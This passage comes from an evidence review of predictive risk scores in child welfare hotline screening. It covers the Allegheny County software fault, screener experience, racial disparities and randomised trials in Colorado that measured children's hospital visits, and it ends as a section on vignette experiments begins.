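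The workers knew about the cameras, and one told a colleague, "this is why they're watching us." They may therefore have followed the procedure more closely or criticised the tool less than usual. Eiermann and colleagues think the workers did not censor themselves much, because they chatted freely about their personal lives and did not know what the researchers would study. That suggests the workers generally behaved naturally, but it is less reassuring about whether they opened the score every time, because they would have known they were supposed to.

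The researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting but could not track them across meetings. The county drew its teams from about 30 frontline staff and 10 supervisors, so a complaint that appears in several transcripts may come from the same person.

The recordings also come from a single wealthy county where high scores are relatively uncommon, so teams had fewer chances to be persuaded by one. The county has since updated the tool, and the teams moved their meetings online during the pandemic. The share of referrals they investigate fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025, as the agency tried to correct for the over-reporting of families of colour. Workers who have now seen hundreds of scores may trust them more than these teams did, or may no longer discuss them.

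## Administrative records: wrong scores, experience and race

The Douglas County recordings let researchers hear workers dispute scores, but only on about two hundred referrals. Allegheny County's databases hold the scores and final decisions for tens of thousands of referrals, but none of the discussion. They also cover a period of more than a year when the Allegheny tool showed some workers the wrong score, an error that nobody could ethically have introduced as an experiment.

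### A fault in the scores

When a screener ran the tool, it queried several databases for the family's records. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with a long history of child protection cases as if it had none. The screeners did not know this was happening.

De-Arteaga and colleagues call the number on the screen the shown score. The assessed score is the one the model gives when rerun later with the correct records. If the tool missed some of a family's earlier cases and displayed 12 instead of 17, the shown score is 12 and the assessed score is 17. The two scores were usually equal or close.

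The researchers studied 11,802 referrals that had a score and that staff were free to screen in or out. Before the tool's launch in August 2016, staff screened in 58 percent of the referrals that would have fallen under the high-risk protocol (then called "mandatory screen-in"). After the launch they screened in 71 percent, and the increase came in the first month. The overall share of referrals investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as its staff could handle. To make room, staff screened out more of the referrals with low and medium scores.

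The default may explain more of this change than the score itself. In a 2022 working paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 23,626 referrals from before and after the launch, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. After the launch, the odds of an investigation roughly tripled for top-risk referrals relative to the others. Apart from that jump, higher scores predicted an investigation no more strongly than they had before anyone could see them, although a further check suggested that the relationship strengthened somewhat among high scores.

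Staff screened in 66 percent of all the referrals for which the tool displayed the default, and 57 percent of those for which it did so by mistake, because of the fault. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at resisting false alarms, but most of the families wrongly placed under the protocol were still investigated. Some of them would have been investigated anyway. In the regression, the odds of an investigation were about twice as high when the default appeared by mistake, but the true figure could be anywhere from no effect to a fourfold increase.

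Staff did better when the shown score was too low. Among referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. If they had relied only on the shown score, the two rates would have been the same. Staff also investigated top-risk referrals about equally often regardless of the shown score, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

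Screeners rarely corrected scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. One reason may be caution, as in Douglas County, where both changed decisions were towards investigating. Scores that are too high may also be harder to spot than scores that are too low. A screener who has just read about three earlier investigations will be surprised by a low score of 6, but to recognise an inflated score she would have to work out which record had raised it.

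### What the workers had noticed

Workers could have corrected the low scores using two sources of information. They knew the allegation from hearing the call or reading a report of it, and the first version of the tool did not use the allegation. They could also open the county's data system on another screen and see the records the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention both sources but cannot separate their effects.

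If the call alerted workers to the wrong scores, the fault shows the value of contextual knowledge, which even a perfectly working model lacks. But if workers noticed the errors by reading the records, it shows only that people with accurate data can correct a tool that lacks it, and repairing the software would make that correction unnecessary.

The records seem the more likely explanation, because the gap between a family's assessed and shown scores comes entirely from facts in databases. A phone call could reveal that gap only indirectly, for example if callers tend to make more serious allegations about families with long histories.

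A second study allows a rough test of this. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined 14,475 referrals for which both scores were available. (This is Lingwei Cheng. Hao-Fei Cheng led the fieldwork on racial disparities.) Among referrals with the same shown score, staff were 27 percentage points more likely to screen in those whose score was too low than those whose score was correct. The difference fell to 16 points after adjustment for the month and the supervisor, and only to 12 after further adjustment for the ages of the people involved, who had called and which of 237 kinds of abuse or neglect the caller had alleged. If workers had been reacting mainly to the allegations, that last step should have removed much more of the difference. However, the categories do not capture a caller's tone or the details of a story, so the call may still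 explain some of what remains.

Neither explanation accounts for one result in the working paper. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for referrals whose displayed score was too low as for referrals with the same *assessed* score and no error. Workers who fully corrected for the fault would have treated the two groups alike. The groups must therefore have differed in some other way, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that whether the fault occurred depended partly on the characteristics of the case.

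The way researchers calculated the assessed score may also have contributed. They used the records as they stood later, and the people on a referral can change roles over time, for instance when someone new becomes the alleged perpetrator. If investigations prompt such changes, a decision to investigate could itself raise the assessed score and make the original look too low. The researchers think role changes affected scores little compared with the false zeros. Still, some of the apparent skill in the 60 percent figure may come from differences between the referrals unrelated to workers catching errors.

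The fault is good evidence that workers don't simply obey the score, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on a correct one. It also suggests that workers' ability to catch errors depends on having access to the files and time to read them. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying the tool's inputs might have helped workers spot the false zeros, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the original records.

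### Senior, junior and temporary screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped. The screeners in their data had learned to read the raw records before the score was introduced, and new recruits who had always worked with one might not develop the same skill.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by sorting 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it. Sixteen junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. The other 49 were temporary staff, who handled about a quarter of the referrals. The referrals' average scores were nearly the same in all three groups.

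Junior screeners corrected the faulty scores as well as senior ones. Outside the high-risk protocol, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points among senior screeners, 15 among junior screeners and 14 among temporary staff. People who had never done the job without the tool were no worse at noticing that it had missed something. The result also fits the idea that workers were comparing the score with the file, since looking up a family's history takes less expertise than judging a caller's story.

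Junior screeners' decisions did follow the score more closely than senior screeners' decisions. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score shown to senior screeners was associated with a 0.8-percentage-point rise in the chance of an investigation. For junior screeners, the rise was 1.1 percentage points. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, this amounts to a difference of about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for junior screeners.

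Junior screeners also sent fewer families for investigation overall than senior screeners did. Calculated from the published coefficients, the gap was nearly 10 points at a score of 1 but only about 4 points at a score of 20. The juniors' closer agreement with the tool therefore came mostly from closing more low-scoring referrals. They may have taken low scores as permission to close, while senior screeners may have kept to habits they formed before scores were available.

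Other explanations also fit the records. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, and the scores may not capture that complexity. Experienced staff who stayed in the job may also have been more cautious than those who left. Inexperience alone does not easily explain the temporary screeners' decisions, which followed the score no more closely than the senior screeners' did. The comparison included only 27 regular screeners, so a few unusual people could account for much of the difference between the senior and junior groups.

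Workers' decisions matched the scores more closely after the county fixed the software in February 2019. While the fault lasted, each extra point on the score shown to workers went with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, among referrals involving Black or white children and with other recorded characteristics held equal. After the repair, the rise was 1.9 percentage points. Workers may have come to trust the tool more, but the association would have risen even if they had ignored it, because a correct score matches what they read in the files. The county had also just introduced version 2 of the tool, which takes the type of allegation into account.

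### Two findings about race

About half of the referrals that staff in Allegheny County can screen out involve a Black child, while 13 percent of the county's residents are Black. Two groups of researchers have studied how the tool affects this inequality, and their findings seem to conflict. One found that workers' decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. The other found that decisions became less unequal once workers had the score.

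Both studies measure the racial gap, which is the percentage of Black children or referrals that staff screen in minus the percentage for white ones. But they compare workers' decisions with different alternatives. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used their hypothetical policy of screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. It would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers who had the tool screened in 62 percent and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points.

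Workers narrowed the gap without consistently favouring one group, and they often departed from the policy in both directions for both races. They closed referrals for 22 percent of all Black children and 18 percent of all white children whom the policy would have sent for investigation. They also investigated children whom the policy would have screened out, about 13 percent of Black children and 19 percent of white children.

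The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong files. In the original data, one identity number could belong to several children, and the rules for leaving out families with an open case differed from the county's own. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated every calculation with the corrected data:

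| Who decides | Original gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone, cut-off 15 | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |

The main finding holds in the corrected data, but the case for using 15 as the cut-off is weaker because the policy no longer matches the number of investigations that staff ordered. It would have sent roughly a quarter more Black and white children for investigation than the workers did, so some of the gap might come from investigating more children. A much stricter policy gives the finding some support. If the county had investigated only the top-risk referrals, it would have screened in 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children, a gap of nearly 12 points, which is still well above the workers' 7.

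Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the exercise is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They are right that the exercise cannot show how the tool affected decisions. But it does show what would happen if a county short of money let the score replace its screeners, a question some critics of the tool have raised.

### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with workers before it existed, using referrals from 2010 to 2020. To remove changes that affected everyone, they used a method called difference-in-differences:

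effect = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral if it involved a Black child. After the launch, this gap narrowed by 2.0 points, or 19 percent. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, reporters and ages, the gap was 5.9 points before the tool and narrowed by 2.7 points, or 46 percent. It narrowed most, by 8.8 points, among referrals with scores of 19 and 20. White children with high scores became much more likely to get an investigation, which suggests that the high-risk default caused most of the narrowing.

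Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who built the tool, wrote the analysis with one other author, although the county did not commission it. Chouldechova, who worked on both studies of the software fault, had earlier written with the developers about how they built and audited the model. These connections are a reason to look for confirmation from researchers without such ties, though they do not make the results wrong.

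Even if following a risk score alone would produce a wider racial gap than workers' own decisions do, giving workers the score can still narrow the gap in their decisions. In a hypothetical county, 60 of every 100 Black children and 40 of every 100 white children have high scores. Before the tool is introduced, staff investigate 70 percent of high-scoring Black children and 60 percent of high-scoring white children. They also investigate 40 percent of low-scoring Black children and 30 percent of low-scoring white children. Overall, they investigate 58 of every 100 Black children and 42 of every 100 white children, a gap of 16 percentage points. Investigating every child with a high score and no others would widen the gap to 20 points.

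Now suppose that staff see the scores and start investigating 80 percent of high-scoring children and 30 percent of low-scoring children, regardless of race. They investigate 60 Black children and 50 white children, so the gap falls to 10 points. The remaining gap comes from the unequal scores, since workers no longer treat children with the same score differently by race. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a smaller change in the same direction.

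### How solid the fall is

The two findings are compatible, but the evidence that the tool narrowed the gap is weaker than the evidence that the score alone would have widened it. In the corrected data that Stapleton and colleagues used, the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 points after. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in their working paper, although they agree that workers' decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been.

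These results do not rule out a fall of 2 points, because both cover much shorter periods. The working paper divides about 23,600 referrals by race and period, so its estimate of the change in the gap has a standard error of at least 1.3 points. The researchers treated results as significant only at the 1 percent level, which would require a change of more than 3 points. They could easily have missed a fall of the size that Rittenhouse and colleagues report.

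It is harder to establish that the tool caused the fall. The county introduced the tool for every eligible referral at once, so there is no comparison group of screeners who worked without it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues do not attribute the change in their own data to the tool because other policies changed around the same time, including the state's law on who must report suspected abuse. Rittenhouse and colleagues have a longer record from before the launch and found no obvious sign that the rates for Black and white children were already converging. But if a separate effort to reduce bias had begun in the same months, its effect would look just like the tool's. The randomised trial in *Better Together?* avoids this problem and found a narrower racial gap in investigations among low-scoring children.

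Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at what happened after an investigation. The racial gap in how often the agency opened a case narrowed by 5 to 6 points, and the gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 3 points. Investigators never see the score, so these changes must come from which families the hotline sent them. Investigations of white families more often led to an open case, which suggests that staff were choosing more serious referrals. Investigations of Black families less often led to a removal, and the researchers offer two explanations. The tool may have helped workers reach Black children earlier, before a removal became necessary. Or it may have flagged Black families with little short-term risk, whose referrals workers would otherwise have closed. Under the second explanation, the gap in removals narrowed partly because more Black families went through a needless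 investigation.

Cheng and Chouldechova's third result is that race itself had little or no link with decisions. After the county repaired the software, staff were 5.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral about a Black child than one about a white child with the same score. When the researchers also allowed for the month, the supervisor and the details of the referral, the difference fell to 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. While the fault lasted, it created part of the gap, because scores that were too high more often belonged to white children. A white child with a shown score of 14 was therefore more likely than a Black child with the same shown score to have a true score below 14.

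Race may still play a part. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, that difference is already reflected in a family's past reports and in the allegations in a new report, and a regression that controls for both will hide it. The researchers acknowledge that they may therefore underestimate the effect of race.

The records also do not show why workers' disagreements with the score narrowed the gap. When Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked staff in 2021, four screeners and three supervisors said they did not decide on the basis of race. But five screeners said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported, and one thought a "colorblind assessment" missed the point. A supervisor who had tried to judge each case as a whole called the narrower gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Staff were explaining a pattern in decisions from 2016 to 2018, some of which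 other people may have made.

A smaller racial gap in investigation rates is not necessarily fairer. If Black children in the county face more danger on average, perhaps because more of their families are poor, some difference may be justified. No study here measures danger independently of the agency's own decisions.

### Checking whether an override was right

Without an independent measure, it is also difficult to say whether workers improved on the score. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision to close as accurate if neither happened. In their original data, the score alone was accurate for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the workers were accurate for 50.4 percent and the score for 48.4 percent. Stapleton and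 colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

Better data would not fully solve the problem. Any measure based on removals makes closed referrals look safer than they were, and many workers were judging immediate safety rather than predicting removals.

De-Arteaga and colleagues instead checked whether investigators accepted a family for services. Among investigated referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, investigators accepted more than half of those whose shown score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This is encouraging because investigators had visited the home and did not know the score. But they could read the same family history that had probably alerted the screener, so their opinion was not completely independent.

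This check works only for referrals that staff screened in. When a supervisor overrides the high-risk protocol and closes a referral, no investigator visits the home, and the records show at most whether somebody calls again. None of the studies analysed supervisors' written reasons for these overrides.

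## Field trials: what changed when teams were given a score

Allegheny County gave the score to all its screeners at once, which left no group working without it in the same months for comparison. Three studies in the western United States compared teams that could see a score with teams in the same agency that could not. Two of them assigned access at random.

### A trial in a large Colorado county

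*Better Together?* reports the larger of the two randomised trials, which the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran from November 2020 to March 2022. The analysis covers 4,681 children, who appeared on 2,832 referrals. A computer assigned whole households to have a score or not, usually through the mother. Families were meant to keep their assignment if somebody reported them again.

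Three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning. One member looked up records while another typed notes, and somebody read the whole allegation aloud. Then a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It listed a score for each child in treatment-group households, displaying the highest most prominently, but showed no score for the control group. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision. Douglas County's teams, by contrast, saw the score only after they had decided.

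Managers encouraged teams to consult the tool but did not require it. Teams recorded a score in 73 percent of the decisions when one was available, and some may have looked at a score without recording it. Grimon and Mills compared all the children whose teams could see a score with all those whose teams could not. Their main results therefore measure the effect of offering a score, whether or not the team looked at it.

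Teams investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they had a score. Teams with and without scores investigated almost the same share of children at every risk level, including the highest. Children whose teams had scores still went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, a difference that an analysis of the decisions alone would have missed.

### Measuring harm with hospital records

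To measure harm independently of the agency's own files, Grimon and Mills linked the children to records from hospitals across the state and counted six kinds of visit:

- emergency, urgent or trauma visits
- injuries
- emergency visits that better routine care might have prevented, such as some asthma attacks
- visits related to drugs or alcohol
- visits for assault or self-harm
- visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment

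They started counting 30 days after the referral, because an investigator who finds an untreated problem may send the child to a doctor.

To combine the six counts, they converted each to a common scale:

standardised count = (child's visits − control group's mean) / control group's standard deviation

The harm index is the average of the six results, with that average rescaled in the same way, and a lower number is better. A rare kind of visit, such as one with a maltreatment code, raises the index much more than an ordinary emergency visit.

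Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5 times in 100. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

Injury visits fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). The estimated fall of 21 percent is imprecise, with an approximate 95 percent interval, based on the standard error, from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. Doctors recorded maltreatment too rarely for the trial to show whether it fell.

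The agency's own records did not show a clear improvement. The trial detected no change in how often people reported the children again. It was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals, which affected only about 3.5 percent of children in the control group.

### Choosing different children at the same score

A score can reduce harm even if teams investigate the same share of children at each score, provided it helps them choose better among children with the same score. For example, a team might investigate 30 of 100 children who all score 20. Ten of the 100 would be badly hurt without intervention, and an investigation prevents half of such injuries. Without the score, the team investigates four of those ten, and eight children are hurt. With the score, it still investigates 30 children but includes eight of the ten, and six are hurt.

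In this example, the average reliance on the score is zero because seeing the score made the team more likely to investigate some children and less likely to investigate others, and the changes cancelled out.

All 100 children had a score of 20, so the team could not have used the score to identify which of them were in danger. The team must have learned that from something else, such as the new allegation or a change in the household. The formal account of a good override depends on this contextual knowledge.

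The trial offers some evidence that teams with access to a score made better choices. Children whom these teams declined to investigate had 0.06 standard deviations less harm afterwards than those declined by teams without access (p < 0.1). Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children sent to them by teams with access, compared with 6 percent of those sent by teams without it. The investigators had no access to the tool, although they could have found the score in the meeting notes.

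The difference was largest among children who had the highest score, 20, and whom teams did not investigate. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only about 0.1 above in the treatment group (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams with the tool still closed many referrals that scored 20, but the children in those referrals seem to have been safer.

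Better choices would have to be very effective to explain the whole fall in harm. Randomisation made the two groups equally endangered on average at the start. Teams did not investigate about 70 percent of the children, so if those children were 0.06 standard deviations safer in the treatment group, the other 30 percent must have been more endangered by some amount d:

0.7 × (−0.06) + 0.3 × d = 0, so d = 0.14

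For the index to fall by 0.05 overall, the investigated children must also have ended up slightly better off than those investigated in the control group. Their investigations, and any help that followed, would have had to prevent all of the extra 0.14 and a little more, which is possible but a lot to expect. The estimates are imprecise, so the improvement in the choices and the benefit from it could both be smaller.

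### What teams wrote in their notes

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the current report. They looked for signs of this in the notes that teams typed during their discussions.

The researchers first used software to sort notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics, then tested whether a model could tell from the topics alone which teams had access to a score. The notes differed only slightly. Given one note from each group, the model would pick the one from a team with a score about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing.

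The researchers then counted words that fitted their hypotheses. Access to the tool raised the share of children whose notes mentioned siblings or custody from 59 to 63 percent (p = 0.059). The share whose notes included words about time, such as "prior", "new" and "sober", also rose, from 65 to about 69 percent (p = 0.039). Teams that ask whether the drinking is new or whether the children now live with their father are considering facts that the score leaves out.

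These word counts are weak evidence about attention. The tool lists a score for each child, so a team copying the scores into its notes has an extra reason to mention siblings. "Prior" could also mean that the team talked more about history, which the score already reflects. The notes also include only what somebody chose to type, which may be a small part of what the team considered.

If the attention explanation is right, the tool should also help most with complicated referrals. Nearly all the measured benefit did come from referrals whose notes expressed uncertainty, from discussions of at least 15 minutes, and from children with a recent worrying hospital visit. But children like these also had more harm in the control group. A child who would never have gone to hospital cannot have fewer visits, so a tool that improved all decisions equally could still show its largest effect here.

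*Better Together?* includes a mathematical model of how this might work. A worker has a noisy impression of how much danger a child is in, and combines it with the average for all children:

estimate = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression

γ = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of the noise)

Suppose the average risk is 10 percent, the worker's impression of one child is 30 percent, and the two variances are equal. Then γ is 1/2 and her estimate is 20 percent. If the tool halves the variance of the noise, γ rises to 2/3 and the same impression gives an estimate of about 23 percent. She gives her impression more weight because she has had time to form a better one. This result depends on the model's assumption that the tool reduces noise.

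### Chance and other explanations

There is still a serious possibility that the fall in injuries was due to chance. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and the result depends somewhat on the method. A simple count of distinct visits of these kinds fell by 13 percent, with a p-value of 0.10. The estimated fall in injuries also shrank from 29 percent in the January 2025 version of *Better Together?* to 21 percent in the February 2026 version. The researchers removed 544 children they had included in an earlier draft, because overflow teams that did not use the tool had handled those referrals.

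The strongest statistical result is for the 1 percent of children who suffered the most harm. Access to the score cut a child's chance of being in this group by 60 percent (p = 0.004). The group is only 47 of the 4,681 children, and the published rates imply that roughly 31 were in the control group and 16 in the treatment group. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and different outcomes in a few families could change the result considerably.

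Errors in the randomisation add a little more doubt. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the tool and supplied the group assignments, accidentally overwrote those of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded. A later correction moved 80 children from the control group to the treatment group partway through the trial. Under the least favourable assumption about children who switched, the p-value for the harm index rises from 0.046 to 0.10.

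Several results make other explanations less likely. The agency did not investigate more families or provide measurably more services. Families in the treatment group did not avoid hospitals, since their total visits hardly changed. Workers knew they were in a trial, but the same workers handled both groups on the same days. The researchers found no sign that teams had neglected control families to concentrate on the treatment group, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule this out.

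Teams tried to open a score but could not for 11 percent of the children in the treatment group. These children fared about as well as the control group, as one would expect if the score itself mattered. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the main estimate.

Checking the tool cannot explain the difference, because control teams also opened it and wrote "No Score". But seeing any number may lead a team to talk about the family's past, and Grimon and Mills accept that they cannot rule out that the score worked only as a reminder to do so. A trial in which some teams received a plain prompt instead, such as "What has changed since the last referral?", could separate the two effects. If the prompt worked as well, an agency could get the benefit without a predictive model.

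### Simulating decisions by the score alone

State law did not allow the agency to let the score decide, so the researchers simulated it. They ranked the children in the control group by score, assumed that the agency would investigate the top 30 percent, and compared this list with what teams had done. Where the two agreed, they used the child's actual hospital records. They had to make assumptions about the rest:

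| Teams' decision | Decision by score | Assumed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Close | The child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Close | Investigate | An investigation would have reduced harm by a fixed amount, but not below zero visits |

The first assumption favours the score, because it treats every investigation that the score would have cancelled as useless. For the second, the researchers tried a range of values for the fixed benefit. Teams with access to the tool did better than the score alone for any benefit below one standard deviation, which is about twice the difference between children in foster care and the rest, but the differences were not statistically significant. The abstract of *Better Together?* states that people and the algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation", but this simulation doesn't support so firm a claim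 about children's health.

There is stronger evidence that acting on the score alone would have sent significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than teams without the tool did.

The researchers also considered a milder policy like Allegheny's high-risk protocol. Before teams had the tool, such a rule might have caught many children who were later harmed. Once teams had the tool, the children they left uninvestigated at a score of 20 were close to average, so the rule would have added many investigations for little gain.

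### Differences between groups of children

Access to the score appeared to narrow the gaps in harm between groups of children, but none of these changes was statistically significant:

| Group compared with other children | Estimated fall in the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Black children | 62 percent | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 82 percent | 0.16 |
| Girls | 80 percent | 0.10 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | 55 percent | 0.17 |

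Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how they had used their statistical software.

The paper also reports that the tool reduced investigations of Black children with low scores. In the control group, Black children in the lower half of the risk scores were 43 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children, according to the paper's regression table (the text gives 60). Access to the tool removed about 40 points of this gap, a statistically significant change. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

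The result also depends on how the researchers calculated it. The change was smaller and not statistically significant in the analysis they had registered in advance, which used the full scale from 1 to 20 instead of splitting it into two halves. It was also not significant when they added hospital records of race, or when they looked at Black children at all scores together. The trial therefore gives only limited support to the before-and-after evidence from Allegheny that a score can narrow the racial gap in investigations.

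### The Douglas County trial

The other randomised trial took place in Douglas County, where the teams in the recorded meetings worked. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published its results in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. All three also worked on the study of the recordings. None of them helped build the tool, which the county developed with the Centre for Social Data Analytics.

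In Eiermann and colleagues' summary of the main result, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals, and access made no difference for low-risk ones. *Better Together?* reports that discussions also became a little shorter.

The trial could not show whether children were better off. The pandemic disrupted it, and its design made later outcomes hard to compare. The county randomised teams each day instead of families, so a family that somebody reported again got a new chance of having a score. If half the teams had access, a family with three referrals would have a 7 in 8 chance that at least one team saw its score:

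1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

Families with many referrals, who tend to be at highest risk, would then rarely be in a true control group. The larger trial largely avoided this problem by assigning each household only once.

The timing of the score may partly explain why the two trials found different changes in decisions. In Douglas County, teams saw the score when little discussion was left, though a high score could still lead them to investigate. In the larger county, teams saw it before they had settled on a decision. But the counties also differed in wealth, team size and how often they investigated, and neither trial varied when teams saw the score.

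### Scores in the morning only

Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large western county, which introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, the county's software could show scores to morning teams but not to afternoon teams. Vaithianathan leads the centre that develops these tools.

The data cover about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each describing one child on one referral. Haim and Vaithianathan planned to use difference-in-differences, the method that Rittenhouse and colleagues applied in Allegheny, to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool was launched. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average scores were the same. The earlier rates matter because morning teams may have investigated more often even before the tool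 arrived. But Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that the planned comparison was impossible because the timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period.

Haim and Vaithianathan's main results come from 6,845 observations and compare referrals where teams used the tool with referrals where they didn't. Facilitators could choose whether to open it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. With all the controls in place, referrals in the second-lowest of five risk categories were about 9 percentage points less likely to be investigated when teams used the tool. The difference was similar in the middle category and close to zero in the lowest. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool reduced investigations of low-risk families and did not increase them for high-risk ones.

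A table in the paper's appendix complicates this conclusion. It compares about 22,800 observations by whether a score was *available*, which is closer to the original plan. The investigation rate fell by 2 to 4 percentage points in the three lower risk categories. The change for high-risk referrals was 8.5 points higher than the change in the lowest category, a statistically significant difference. This looks more like the Douglas result. The study is useful evidence that the tool had modest effects, but weaker evidence about which families it affected.

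The county's software also coloured each score from green to red and gave it a label from "very low" to "very high". Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just on either side of each boundary, where the predicted risk is almost the same but the colour changes. Most boundaries made no difference, but teams investigated referrals just inside red more often than those just inside orange, and more often chose the formal type of investigation. The county had not told them to treat red as a recommendation. Some of a score's influence may therefore come from how it is presented.

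### Effects that fade

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool's effects came mostly in the early months and then weakened, although none of their tables splits the results by period. Yet teams opened the tool more often over time.

Workers may have learned from the scores to assess families' risk in much the same way, even without looking at them. Or they may have learned to ignore the scores. The model may also have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. An agency would need to respond differently to each, since an outdated model needs rebuilding but workers who have learned from the scores need no correction. To tell which explanation applies, an agency could withhold the score at random for a few weeks and check whether decisions change, and whether the scores still predict what happens to children.

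Allegheny saw a similar decline. The county's impact evaluation (Allegheny County, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action or somebody reported the child again within 60 days. The share of accurate decisions rose after the county introduced its tool and related policies, but part of the gain later disappeared.

The larger Colorado trial is inconclusive about whether the effect faded over time. Harm fell by a similar amount among children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the trial. Children who entered in the last quarter showed no effect, but the data covered their hospital visits for only a few months.

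Haim and Vaithianathan warn that a score may stop affecting decisions if workers are free to ignore it, so an agency that wants a lasting effect may have to limit that freedom with a rule. They suggest that agencies consider a default like Allegheny's, partly because the scores predicted removals better than teams' decisions did. But teams were not trying to predict removals, and the larger trial, which measured hospital visits, found little to gain from such a rule.

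### Workers who knew what went into the score

Grimon and Mills report that workers in their trial knew the tool's inputs and what it predicted. Before the trial, trainers used examples to show why a score should not decide a case alone. At the end, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool only summarised history. Allegheny's screeners had to guess at much of this. Knowing this may have helped workers in the trial combine the score with the new allegation without counting the same facts twice.

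The tool was still partly opaque. Nobody explained why a particular family had scored high or low. The full list of candidate inputs was public, but an agreement between the developers and the county kept the list of inputs used in the final model private. Even trained workers can misunderstand the scores, as the Douglas County workers did when they blamed scores on criminal records.

None of these studies can show how much knowing about the model mattered, because none gave some teams more information about it than others. Unlike Allegheny, the Colorado county also had teams make the decisions, showed no default, and let workers ignore the score without explaining why. Any of these differences could explain a better result.

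The larger trial was not fully independent of the tool's developers, because it was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. But Grimon and Mills work at other universities, had funding from a Princeton research centre, and measured harm with hospital records that the developers did not have.

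## Vignette experiments: selective trust and the effect of explanations

The field trials did not settle whether it matters how much workers know about a score. Experiments can test this directly by having officials read a short description of a case, called a vignette, and say what they would do. Researchers randomly vary one thing, such as the advice, its source or its explanation, and compare the answers.

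Suppose 200 hotline screeners read the school counsellor's report about the hungry boy. Half see a score of 6 and half see a score of 17. If 50 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second would investigate, the difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of the score's influence, though some of it may be due to chance. No agency could run this test on real referrals, where wrong scores appear only by accident, as they did in Allegheny County.

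Participants in vignette experiments have no colleagues to consult, and no child suffers if they are wrong. They also know nothing about the case beyond what the researchers wrote. For example, they can't override a score because a grandmother has moved in unless the vignette mentions her. Vignettes can therefore show how people react to advice, but they provide little evidence of how often workers have information that a model lacks.

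*Framing Family Risk in Child Protection* (2026) describes a randomised vignette study, without an algorithm, of how the presentation of a case affected 411 social workers' view of the risk to children. The experiments below involve algorithms, but they tested lawyers, benefits caseworkers, police officers and civil servants rather than hotline screeners.

### Lawyers and judges given a risk score

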